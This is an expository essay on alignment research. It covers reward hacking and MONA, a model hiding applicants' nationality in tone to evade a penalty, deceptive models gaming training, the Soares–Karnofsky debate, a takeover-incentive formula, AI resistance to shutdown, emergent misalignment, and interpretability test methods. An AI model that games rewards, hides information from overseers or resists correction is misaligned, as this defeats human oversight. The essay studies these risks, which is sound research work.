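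In a simpler experiment, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in another box and collect a second reward. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to learn to do this. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for neural-network agents from data released by the original team. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

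Real overseers make mistakes, so Heath replaced the perfect one with a learned model. The best resulting agent never cheated either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent had learned very little, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of what it would do after full training.

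The overseer's judgement also has to stay independent of results. In a task about loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model completed the task. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy and began cheating again. Forecasts by other people could cause a similar problem. If traders in a prediction market noticed a trick and expected it to earn a high reward, an overseer who relied on their prices would approve it.

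MONA has drawbacks even when it works. It cannot stop a trick that takes a single step, such as code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The agent can still benefit from misleading the overseer about the current step. Developers must choose steps small enough to judge, which may be difficult with a very capable system. An overseer will not approve a good idea that looks bad in advance, so MONA would probably not find something like AlphaGo's 37th move.

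Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They also noted that MONA only removes an incentive to cheat, so a model already inclined to cheat, for instance from other training, might do so without being rewarded.

### How long the tasks have become

Farquhar and colleagues observed that developers were increasingly using multi-step reinforcement learning to train systems based on language models. The longer the task, the more opportunities an early step has to affect a later reward. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR estimates how long a task such systems can now complete. It gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity,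 and estimates how long each takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time.

GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test suite doesn't distinguish well between models at that level.

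A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. It does not measure how far back training assigned credit. But METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the agent has to remember what it has tried. To succeed at such tasks, the agent has to take earlier actions that help with later ones, whether it learned to do this from human examples or from rewards.

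Unlike most real work, the tasks are also well specified, and a program can check the results. They resemble the tasks that are easiest to use for reinforcement learning, so long horizons on METR's suite may not carry over to work with vaguer goals. Agents can also fool a program that checks results, so METR checks their runs for reward hacking before it calculates a score.

### When reasoning text drifts from ordinary language

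Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, the policy gradient does not require the steps to mean what they appear to mean. If a model sometimes writes an odd abbreviation that happens to help it reach the right answer, training will make the abbreviation more common, even if no person would understand it. Text prediction would penalise the abbreviation because people do not write it. The reasoning begins in ordinary language because the base model learned from human text, and developers can slow the drift away from ordinary language by penalising departures from the base model's probabilities.

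The loan experiment shows that text can drift in meaning while still looking normal. Gemini rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

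With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon avoided almost all penalties but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's debts as very low relative to her income, though her income barely exceeded her expenses, but for an English applicant with identical finances it stressed how little money was left over. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's decisions matched the original labels much less often, so the decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, the model's decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality, and changing the nationality had little effect.

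At first, the trick needed little coordination between the rewriting and the decision. Later in training, the model developed a better version that needed more, which suggests that the two steps had come to share a code. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. It still used hidden cues, probably because Gemini already tended not to mention nationality and so rarely tried it. The form of drift therefore depends on both the reward and the model's earlier habits.

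Models seem to rely partly on written reasoning for difficult tasks. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without a chain of thought, or written reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of answering questions that take people about three minutes, and that task length had doubled roughly every year since 2019. METR's agents complete tasks that take people hours, but the two projects use different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. If models need written steps for long tasks, an auditor who reads those steps can see part of the computation.

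But the rewritten loan applications were also a necessary part of the computation, and a reader would have misunderstood them. A model can therefore need a text whose words do not have their ordinary meaning. An unfamiliar phrase in a model's reasoning could be shorthand that the model uses, or it could be noise, since the policy gradient reinforces every token in a successful text, including those that contributed nothing. Rewriting the phrase in plain words and running the model from that point would help to distinguish these cases. If the answers get worse, the original wording contributed something that the plain version lacks.

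## Whether predicting people gives a model goals

Some researchers expect a model to develop goals from predicting people who have them, even before reinforcement learning rewards it for later results. This expectation combines three separate claims: that the simulated character has goals, that the model has goals of its own, and that the model's goals resemble human ones. For example, when a novelist writes a poisoner's diary, the poisoner wants someone dead, while the novelist wants to finish the book. A reader who had only the diary would learn little about what the novelist wants.

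### Plans from a predictor without aims

A predictor that ignores the consequences of its predictions still writes plans, because people write them. If a text begins as the diary of a politician who will do anything to win, the predictor gives a high probability to lines that describe schemes against her rival, because such a diarist would write them.

Changing the supposed author can therefore change the apparent goal. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 a heading introducing a full solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that no single solution existed. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety organisation, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. This is more an illustration than a test, because they published one sample for each heading and the model had been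 through post-training.

A character's goals can have real effects if other software acts on the text. A program that carried out whatever the diary proposed would work towards the politician's election, even though the predictor didn't have that goal. The surrounding software can also supply a goal that neither the predictor nor any character has. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a planner that uses a predictor to forecast what a camera will show after each possible action, then picks the action that leads to the most happy people on camera. It might choose an action that only makes people look happy. The harm would come from how the planner used the predictions, and could occur even if they were all accurate.

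Even ordinary human characters could behave unexpectedly. Suppose a company makes decisions by having a model continue an interview with Bill Gates. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the simulated Gates might work out from the questions that the company is using his answers to make decisions. He might then conclude that he is in a simulation, and it is unclear how he would react.

### When the predicted author is another AI

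The larger worry in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is that the author a model predicts may not be a person. The researchers had another GPT-3.5 model write an article about the future of AI, which ended "This article was written by an AI writer." When they put the question of authorship at the start instead, the model gave the author's name as "Sophia". By the end of the article, the text the model had already produced may have led it to predict an AI author. But Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that post-training might also have trained this model to describe itself as an AI.

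They expect the problem to grow because AI systems will produce more of the internet's text and, increasingly, the best work. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by human masters in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. Asking a model for better work than people usually produce can therefore make it more likely to predict what an AI would write.

Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model assumes that one research report in a thousand comes from an AI with harmful aims. Suppose also that a human team has one chance in a million of writing a report that appears to solve the alignment problem, while such an AI has one chance in a hundred. Once the prompt establishes that the report appears to solve the problem, the odds of an AI author are

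(0.001 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 10 to 1

The model would then raise the probability of a very unlikely author to about 91%. These numbers are invented, and different ones could make the effect negligible, but the calculation shows why asking for something improbable is risky.

The model would then try to write what a manipulative AI would write. This can be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who shouldn't be trusted because they are doing their best to give the advice a malicious superintelligence would give. It can happen even if the training text contains no examples of a manipulative AI, as long as the model can infer that one might exist.

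Their main remedy is to ask for predictions of people working in a world without advanced AI. This limits what the model can usefully produce, because the further the requested work exceeds human ability, the less plausible it is that people in such a world produced it. Asking what researchers will have written some years from now is also risky, because if dangerous AI is likely to exist by then, an accurate prediction may include its work. The method is therefore less safe when dangerous AI is more likely, which is also when it is most needed.

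All of these dangers concern the character, and they could occur even if the network had no aims and predicted every text as well as it could.

### Whether prediction is an easy goal to instil

A deceptive agent with its own goals can predict as well as an honest predictor, in which case the two have the same loss. Which one training produces then depends on inductive bias. Hubinger and colleagues consider two ways training might produce the deceptive agent.

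In the first scenario, the model acquires goals early in training that only roughly match the intended one. It then learns what its trainers want before those goals have come to match the intended goal, which gives it a reason to act as its trainers want while keeping its own goals. In the second scenario, the order of learning doesn't matter, and training finds the simplest program that performs well. Such a program could contain a very simple long-term goal and work out, whenever necessary, that behaving well in training serves that goal.

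Both accounts depend on the intended goal being complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a system that understands the world perfectly, because the system still has to pick out what counts as a human preference. Predicting the next token takes an enormous amount of knowledge, but a deceptive agent needs the same knowledge to perform well. The prediction goal only has to add an instruction to use that knowledge for accurate prediction, which should be short. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think that, of the potentially safe and useful approaches they know, prediction has the goal that is easiest to instil.

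The instruction isn't as short as it looks, because the model also needs a rule for which text to predict. The way developers collect training text has been compared to a camera pointed at the world. During training, many descriptions of this camera give the same predictions, such as "whatever appears on these websites between 2015 and 2022" and "whatever text resembles the input". Their predictions can differ later, and the safer descriptions may take longer to specify. A deceptive agent could skip specifying a description and use whichever one gained it the most power, but it would need its own rule for recognising success.

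Even a small difference in simplicity could matter. One standard formal preference for simplicity halves a program's weight for each extra bit in its description. A deceptive goal five bits shorter than the goal of prediction would then be favoured 32 to 1, and many different long-term goals could lead to deception. Nobody has measured these lengths in a real network, and gradient descent may not follow this formula. The argument is good evidence that prediction is easier to instil than human preferences, but weaker evidence that training will instil it.

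### Why training might not lengthen a model's goals

Another argument relies on gradient descent taking small steps. A model benefits from deception only if it understands that it is in training, which researchers call situational awareness, and cares about what happens after training. Suppose the advantage of deception is s × h, where s measures situational awareness and h measures how far ahead the model's goals reach. The slope with respect to h is s, and the slope with respect to s is h. If s and h both start at zero, both slopes are zero, so on this account the advantage of deception would not lead gradient descent to increase either one.

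Slightly longer goals would not help even a model that understood its situation. If training continues for months, a model that cares only about the next hour gains nothing by deceiving its trainers to gain a later opportunity. Any concern for later tokens that affected its outputs would make its current predictions worse, so gradient descent would shorten its goals again long before they extended past the end of training.

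This argument is convincing for a model whose goals grow gradually, but it has two weak points. One is that situational awareness can develop for other reasons. Hubinger and colleagues note that it helps a model predict papers about AI, the behaviour of AI companies and the effects of how developers select the training text. When a commenter objected that careful selection makes this awareness more useful, Hubinger agreed that it matters in text prediction, though less than in most other kinds of training.

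The other weak point is that the model may already be able to plan for the long term, because it has to predict people who do. Gradient descent would then only have to connect this ability to the model's own choice of outputs, rather than build a long-term planner step by step. Hubinger and colleagues think this could be relatively easy, especially during reinforcement learning.

One proposal is that a model could acquire goals when developers train it to be helpful. At first, the model predicts what a very helpful agent would write. But this training doesn't require it to keep predicting everyone else, or even to represent the whole of that agent. Gradient descent could discard the rest and keep the part that searches for ways to achieve a goal. To make this less likely, developers could mix ordinary text prediction into the later training, or penalise large departures from the base model's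 probabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may leave the model a predictor and change only which character it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. If it is true, developers could make an assistant safer by choosing a better character, but if it is false, changing the character might leave the model's own goals intact.

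### Alice and the research frontier

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks that imitating people well enough to do important research would probably produce a dangerous system. Holden Karnofsky, who doubts this, summarised their debate in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023). They considered a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3 that could do the work of a leading alignment researcher after training on text prediction. Developers would then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as a hypothetical researcher named Alice would.

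Karnofsky chose this method because it seemed relatively safe. The developers don't push the model to achieve more than a person could, and they have few chances to reward bad behaviour by mistake. Both men agree that a perfect imitation of Alice should be safe, but they disagree about what an imperfect, useful imitation would be like.

The argument compares how quickly a model would learn to pursue convergent instrumental subgoals (such as gaining resources, keeping options open and removing obstacles) with how quickly it would learn to reliably avoid obviously dangerous or unintended acts (such as releasing a biological weapon). A powerful system that had learned to pursue those subgoals but not to reliably avoid such acts would be dangerous.

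Early in training, the model can improve its predictions of Alice by learning simple facts, such as that her favourite colour is blue and that she examines the neurons in a network one after another. Once these facts run out, the model can only improve further by knowing what she will do when she has examined every neuron and nobody has told her how to fit the results together.

Alice would probably ask what she was trying to achieve. She might look for a more general understanding, or identify what was blocking her progress. Soares argues that a model without similar habits would get stuck. It might have Alice examine the first neuron again, or write at length without making progress. A model that succeeds has therefore learned to pursue instrumental subgoals, and it has learned this from everyone in the training text, since people pursue such subgoals all the time.

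The model learns much less from the text about why Alice avoids terrible acts. Soares points out that someone with almost any goal would behave decently in most of the situations Alice has faced, because murdering or robbing colleagues is usually a bad way to get things done. The table gives an example.

| Situation | Alice cares about people | Alice cares only about her project |
|---|---|---|
| Her analysis has stalled | She rethinks her approach | She rethinks her approach |
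| She could rob a colleague but would be caught | She does not | She does not |
| She could seize control of the world undetected | She does not | She does |

If the training text contains only situations like the first two, both descriptions of Alice give the same loss. The two kinds of habit also differ in whether mistakes show up in the work. An imitation that pursues a subgoal badly makes no progress, so it has a reason to correct itself, but if it is slightly wrong about which acts to avoid, nothing in its work will reveal the error.

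Doing frontier research would then take the imitation far from its training text. As it developed new concepts and reconsidered its aims many times, small errors could add up until it had strange goals and a strong ability to pursue them. Soares was about 85% confident in the overall argument.

### Karnofsky's doubts and what they leave open

Karnofsky thinks a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach a model to avoid obviously terrible acts, which is a much lower standard than sharing all of Alice's values. He also doubts that excellent research requires so much reflection. A system might do such research while remaining foolish in many other ways and never reconsidering its aims, and it would then stay closer to situations its training covered.

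Soares's confidence came mainly from working through imagined cases. He would propose a way for the model to go wrong, look for training text that would have corrected it, and then propose a subtler failure. He acknowledged that this exercise was hard to judge because both sides make up the examples. Karnofsky could imagine reaching about 70% confidence by thinking in such detail, but he didn't trust Soares to have thought it through as well as Soares believed. Karnofsky also reported that several machine-learning researchers seemed to understand the argument and reject it, though he was unsure of this.

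The training text may distinguish the two versions of Alice better than the table suggests. It includes diaries, confessions, crime reports and histories of people who gained great power. Some of these people did terrible things when they could get away with it and others did not, so a good predictor has to tell the two groups apart. Soares anticipated part of this objection. His example was a model that might read Alice's kind thoughts as sincere but inconsistent and conclude, through poor philosophy, that she was selfish at heart. He called the example blatant and implausible, and meant it only to illustrate the type of error.

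Karnofsky said it should count against Soares's view if an AI trained with roughly the methods of the time became the main contributor to a serious piece of alignment research. The AI would also have to remain foolish in important ways and show little sign of reconsidering its goals. Soares was less optimistic that this would settle the matter, since he and Karnofsky might disagree about which research was serious.

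A later reviewer of the exchange thought neither side had a decisive case but found a weakness in Karnofsky's position. An imitation of Alice that is too poor can't do the research, while a very good one will also reproduce what she would do with enormous power. The reviewer knew of no guarantee that any level of accuracy in between is both safe and useful. The reviewer also questioned whether a small amount of reinforcement learning would be enough, given how important such training had become by the time of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

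The Alice argument does not require the network to have goals separate from the character's. A consequence-blind predictor could use information about instrumental subgoals only to predict what Alice would do next. If it modeled her values incorrectly, it would produce an Alice with strange goals, and the danger would come from letting that character act. The argument therefore supports the claim about characters more strongly than the claim about the model itself.

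### The argument from alien drives

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that AI systems will have goals but deny that those goals will resemble human ones. In an essay of the same year, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, reconstructed the argument in roughly four steps:

- Current methods produce a complex tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to good behaviour in training.
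- The world that would best satisfy those drives has almost no value for people.
- A superintelligent system would be able to take over and create that world.
- Building superintelligence by current methods would therefore be a catastrophe.

The book's online supplement considers whether training on human text changes the first step. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* compares a language model to an actress, who can play many people without becoming like them. A model learns to act like any of us on request, but Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why this should make the model itself much like a human, particularly since its architecture is so different from a brain's.

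*If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* allows that human concepts might become tangled up with the forces that drive an AI. But it says the AI's final goals would probably depend on how its many internal forces balance one another, and could end up only faintly connected to the human ideas involved. It adds that jumbling together English words would not produce a good set of goals for a superintelligence.

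*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists odd behaviour as evidence. Conversations between language models can turn into gibberish. GPT-5 wrote bad prose that other models judged delightful. Some models have claimed to feel hunger or described a holiday with a former wife.

The last two examples are poor evidence of alien motives. A predictor of human text would write about hunger and marriage because people do. Anthropic's short account of the persona selection model uses a very similar case as evidence of human-likeness. Marks and colleagues mention that Claude once told Anthropic employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Such statements show that a human-like character can appear in a system that is not human, which is compatible with both views. The gibberish and the shared taste for bad prose fit the alien-drives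 argument better, but they concern language and taste and do not show what goals the models have.

### Whether human concepts can shape a model's motives

Carlsmith doubts the first step because models learn human concepts early. A language model already has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness when post-training begins, so training can connect its behaviour to them. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection, but Carlsmith argues that natural selection could hardly have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because people had no such concept until recently.

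A system can understand honesty without caring about it, as skilled liars do. Carlsmith claims only that concepts a system has are more likely to shape its motives than concepts it lacks. He adds that researchers have found many recognisable features inside models, but acknowledges that these are also the ones they are most likely to notice.

Carlsmith also thinks people have counted the evidence unevenly. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved strangely in 2023, many took this as a sign that alignment was difficult. He thinks they should also count later assistants' good behaviour in new situations as some evidence of the opposite. In the cases of deception and resistance to shutdown that he reviewed, models mostly seemed to pursue recognisable aims, such as finishing the task, being helpful or surviving. He had not seen a model scheme in pursuit of a goal utterly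 foreign to people, though he warned that this could change quickly.

This evidence is relevant to whether models' goals resemble human ones, but it can't settle the question for more capable systems, because a model that hid its goals would also appear to behave well. Carlsmith himself finds it plausible that current models' motives would look very strange if we understood them, and he was struck by the eerie reasoning text that OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo published from their work on scheming. But strange wording is weak evidence of strange motives, since reinforcement learning can make reasoning text drift without changing what a model is trying to do.

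### How close the likeness has to be

In his other reply, Carlsmith accepts that AI motives may be alien but questions whether this would lead to catastrophe. An AI left to rule the universe would need exactly the right values, because pursuing slightly wrong ones to the extreme could destroy most of what people care about. Developers could instead aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such systems would need to recognise and reject certain actions, which is more like classifying images than designing an ideal world.

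Image classifiers show that a method unlike a person's can be good enough. They make mistakes that no person would make, especially on pictures altered to fool them, yet they label most new pictures correctly. Carlsmith similarly imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. This AI might still refuse to lie in every dangerous situation it faces. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy too.

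It matters whether the system uses the concept as a filter or tries to maximise it. A person who refuses to lie rules out dishonest options and then chooses among the rest on other grounds. An AI that searched for the most schmonest action would be more likely to find one that is schmonest but not honest.

Carlsmith also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from wanting power to trying to take it. A simplified version of his framework compares the attractions and the costs. Let p be the chance that a takeover succeeds, G the gain over the best permitted option, F the cost of failing, and I the system's aversion to the act itself. The system would attempt a takeover if

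p × G − (1 − p) × F − I > 0

With G = 10, F = 10 and I = 2, a 30% chance of success gives −6, so the system would not try. A 99% chance gives 7.8, so it would. A strange desire that is harmless at 30% is catastrophic at 99%. Carlsmith therefore thinks the argument is much weaker for systems that could not easily take over, which might still be capable enough to help with safety research.

This reply has a weakness that he discusses at length. Companies will want AI systems to pursue results, such as making money, over months or years. A system that searches hard for ways to achieve these results will also search for ways around its restrictions. If it refuses to lie, it may find a harmful plan that involves no lies. Strengthening the aversion helps, but an extreme aversion might make the system too cautious to use.

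Alien concepts make it harder for people to predict where the restrictions will fail. So Carlsmith's reply shows that strangeness alone doesn't guarantee catastrophe, but it doesn't show that imperfect restrictions will hold. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the good behaviour of superhuman systems with strange drives.

### What narrow training reveals about characters

Experiments in which a small amount of training changes a model's overall behavior are a more direct test of where its apparent goals come from. Betley and colleagues drew attention to this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Persona selection model*, further training on narrow harmful data, such as code with security flaws, leads a model to respond harmfully to unrelated prompts.

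The persona selection model offers an explanation. According to Marks and colleagues, text prediction teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real and fictional people, and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. A malicious person is much more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code, so training on such code shifts the model towards a malicious character, who would also give harmful advice about other things.

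For example, suppose a model gives a 1% probability to a malicious author and 99% to a helpful one, and that the malicious author is ten times as likely to write flawed code. After one example of flawed code, the odds are about 10 to 99. After two, they are about 100 to 99, and the two authors are almost equally likely. Real training adjusts parameters instead of applying Bayes' rule, but it could have a similar effect. If this explanation is right, training on the same code should change the model's character much less when the user asks for flawed code to teach a class on security, because a helpful author would supply it too.

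Emergent misalignment is mainly relevant to the claim that characters have goals. It suggests that a model's apparent aims can change along with the character. It also suggests that the model links different kinds of bad conduct, much as people do when they judge someone, which is some evidence for human-like concepts. But the effect could also occur without a character, if training only strengthened a general tendency towards harmful output. Either way, it doesn't show that the network has lasting goals of its own.

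The change also spreads differently than it would in a person. A programmer who got into the habit of writing careless code would not usually become cruel, but someone who read only the code might well suspect the programmer of bad intentions. Emergent misalignment therefore resembles an inference about an author more than a change in personality, as one would expect from a system trained to predict text.

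Some of the assistant's human traits seem to come from the base model. Marks and colleagues report that assistants often appear to express emotions, such as frustration with a difficult task, although nobody explicitly trained them to. This supports the idea that post-training draws on characters the model had already learned. It is harder to tell how much of Claude's warmth comes from the base model, because Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly.

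If assistants take their character partly from text about AI, a model trained on many stories about treacherous machines might learn that treachery is typical of its role. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding examples of admirable AI characters to the training data. Removing the bad examples would be less reliable, because a model can infer that a malicious AI is possible without being trained on examples of one. It would also remove knowledge the model needs when researchers use it to study dangerous AI. Experiments that vary the training text about AI would show how a model comes to adopt a character, but a better-behaved character would not rule out separate goals in the network.

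### Human-like systems can also be dangerous

If the human-likeness assumption were right about motives, an AI system would be easier to understand, but that would not make it safe. The reviewer of the Soares and Karnofsky exchange thought that many people would abuse unlimited power in ways catastrophic for almost everyone else. Human history gives ample reason to agree. A model that learned from everyone's writing could reproduce such a person as accurately as it could reproduce Alice.

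Good people might also behave badly in an AI's position. No human author has worked for millions of users at once, had copies running in parallel or faced replacement by a newer version, so the training text shows only indirectly how a decent person would respond. Developers also want an AI to let them shut it down and change its values. It would be wrong to demand the equivalents, death and brainwashing, of a human, and Carlsmith points out that people generally resist them. An assistant with an ordinary person's attitude to its own survival might therefore resist its developers.

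## How to test a claim about what a system has learned

Hubinger warned that a training rationale based only on inductive bias includes no way to check which system training has produced. Experiments on trained networks can provide that check, but only for claims precise enough for a result to contradict. "Language models plan" is too vague, because almost any result fits some meaning of "plan".

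Researchers can make a claim testable by deciding six things in order. An example is the claim that a model chooses a rhyme word before it starts a line of verse.

1. State the claim at one level: the model's answers, its algorithm or its motives. The rhyme claim is about the algorithm, so good rhymes alone do not support it.
2. Name the strongest rival explanation. Here, the rival is that the model writes the line word by word and looks back for the sound it has to match only when it reaches the end.
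3. Find a case where the two explanations predict different results. Both predict good rhymes. If researchers replace the activations at the line break, only the planning explanation predicts a different rhyme.
4. Choose the training stage that the claim is about. A claim about text prediction needs a base model, because post-training might have taught an assistant to plan.
5. Add controls, which are comparisons that leave out the supposed cause. For example, researchers can change unrelated activations by the same amount.
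6. Decide before the experiment which result would count against the claim, such as the new rhyme appearing in fewer than 10% of lines.

The last step matters because a network has so many places to look. If researchers test 32 layers at ten positions each, and accept any result that chance alone would produce one time in twenty, they will find about 16 apparent plans in a network that has none. Neuroscientists demonstrated this mistake in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a language network whose parameters are random. Some of the network's activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative.

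### A worked case with illustrative numbers

Suppose researchers initially consider planning and its rival hypothesis equally likely. They then run two experiments on the rhyme claim. In one, they use a probe to try to read the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break. In the other, they change those activations. The probabilities here are illustrative.

| Result | Probability if the model plans | Probability if it does not |
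|---|---|---|
| The probe reads the coming rhyme | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The intervention changes the rhyme | 0.8 | 0.05 |

Each result multiplies the odds of planning by the probability of that result if the system plans, divided by its probability if the system doesn't. A successful probe multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2, a probability of 0.6. A successful intervention then multiplies them by 0.8/0.05 = 16, which brings them to 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96.

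A successful intervention is stronger evidence of planning than a successful probe because interventions rarely succeed on a model that doesn't plan. This is true even though an intervention is less likely than a probe to succeed on a model that does. A probe often succeeds without planning because the last word of the first line already narrows down the rhyme, and a trace of that word at the line break may be enough for the probe to predict it.

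If the intervention had failed after the probe succeeded, the odds would have been 1.5 × 0.2/0.95, or about 0.32, and the probability of planning would have dropped to 0.24. Ma and Rui got a successful probe and a failed intervention at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models they tested.

If the probe found no plan, the probability that one exists would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. This assumes that the probe detects a plan nine times out of ten when there is one. That rate may be too high, because most probes detect only information that a weighted sum of activations can recover.

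Researchers can multiply in this way only if the results are independent under each explanation. Probes on three neighbouring layers will usually succeed or fail together, so the second and third add almost no evidence to the first. Treating them as independent would still raise the probability to 0.77.

The conclusion depends heavily on how often a method succeeds when the claim is false, shown in the right-hand column. Researchers cannot know this rate without measuring it, and controls are a way to estimate it.

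### Probes and control tasks

A probe is itself a small trained model, so it may learn a task that has nothing to do with what the network computes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure this. Researchers give the inputs random labels and train an identical probe to predict them. They then calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe identifies the coming rhyme sound 80% of the time. For the control, researchers assign each word that ends a first line a random number from 1 to 20, and the probe has to predict that number. If it succeeds 75% of the time, its selectivity is only 0.05, and it probably did well on the real task by recognising individual words. If it succeeds 5% of the time, as guessing would, the selectivity is 0.75.

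The result depends on how the researchers divide their data between training and testing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a control probe can score well by memorising words if the same words occur in both. For some tasks, the experimenters therefore made sure that no word sequence occurred in both, so memorising could not help the control probe, but the real probe could still apply what it had learned to new sequences. Selectivity figures from studies that divide their data differently are not comparable.

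In a clear-cut case, the control probe learns nothing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this for a task with nested brackets, where the control probes were right about 24% of the time, no better than guessing, and the real probes were right every time.

But random labels do not rule out every shortcut. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model saw a published test during training. The seen and unseen questions might also differ in style, and a probe could detect that difference instead. The method therefore requires a second control, the best classifier that researchers can build from surface differences alone. For the rhyme claim, the equivalent is a program that predicts the coming rhyme from the last word of the first line. If this program does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has already chosen its word.

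Researchers can also run the same analysis on a network with random parameters, or on meaningless input. AlKhamissi and colleagues did both when they compared models with brain recordings. Centred kernel alignment, a common similarity measure, gave random token sequences about the same score as real sentences, and gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones. The regression method they chose instead distinguished real from random text much better. Even with that method, the trained models' raw score fell by half when the test passages came from topics not used to fit the regression.

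Even a probe that passes all these controls cannot show that the network uses the information. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which looks for upcoming story events instead of single words, therefore separates two questions: whether researchers can read a future event from the activations, and whether changing the activations changes which events the model writes.

### Interventions and redundant pathways

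Interventions also need a control, because damaging a network almost anywhere may change what it writes. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 sometimes chose the wrong article when they set its features for the planned noun to zero, but much the same happened when they zeroed random features. Multiplying the noun features improved its choices, while multiplying random features never did, so the improvement is better evidence of planning than the errors are.

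An intervention can fail even though the claim is true. Networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same answer, so removing one makes no difference. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction from the activations does not test whether a network needs the information stored there. Researchers can train a new probe after the removal to check whether the information survives in another form.

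The opposite error is harder to notice. An intervention may put the network in a state that no ordinary text would cause, and the network may then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports unnatural states across a wide range of methods and notes that some experiments multiply features by as much as 15. Many of these deviations are harmless because later layers ignore them. But in an ordinary network, nobody knows which successes are genuine, so the method can't be checked against known answers.

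### Models built with a known property

Researchers can avoid this problem by building the answer into the model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four existing language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

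Each planted unit measures the activations in one direction and computes

output = max(0, measurement − threshold)

Liu and Chen set the threshold just above the highest measurement on any of their prompts. If the highest is 4.0 and the threshold is 4.5, the unit stays at zero on every prompt and the model behaves as it did before. An intervention that pushes the measurement to 6.0 raises the unit's output to 1.5, which can change the answer. The experimenters then repeat any successful intervention with the planted pathway removed. If the answer flips back, the success was false because it depended on that pathway.

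They ran about 1.4 million interventions. The worst results came from a popular method that searches for the direction in the activations whose replacement most reliably changes the answer. When the planted pathways were present during the search and easy to detect in individual units, they supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of the method's successes on the "he" or "she" task. The search rewarded any direction that changed the answer, including those that used the planted pathways.

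On the "he" or "she" task, two standard measures of how far an intervention moves the activations from their usual values did worse than chance at identifying the false successes. Liu and Chen had more success when they held every unit in later layers within the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This test worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but much less well when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. They describe the latter case as unsolved.

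In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of search that the experimenters had barred from using the genuine signal. So false successes may be rare in ordinary use, but researchers cannot assume that they are. In the worked case, if the intervention succeeded on 40% instead of 5% of models that do not plan, a success would multiply the odds by only 2, and the final probability would be 0.75 instead of 0.96.

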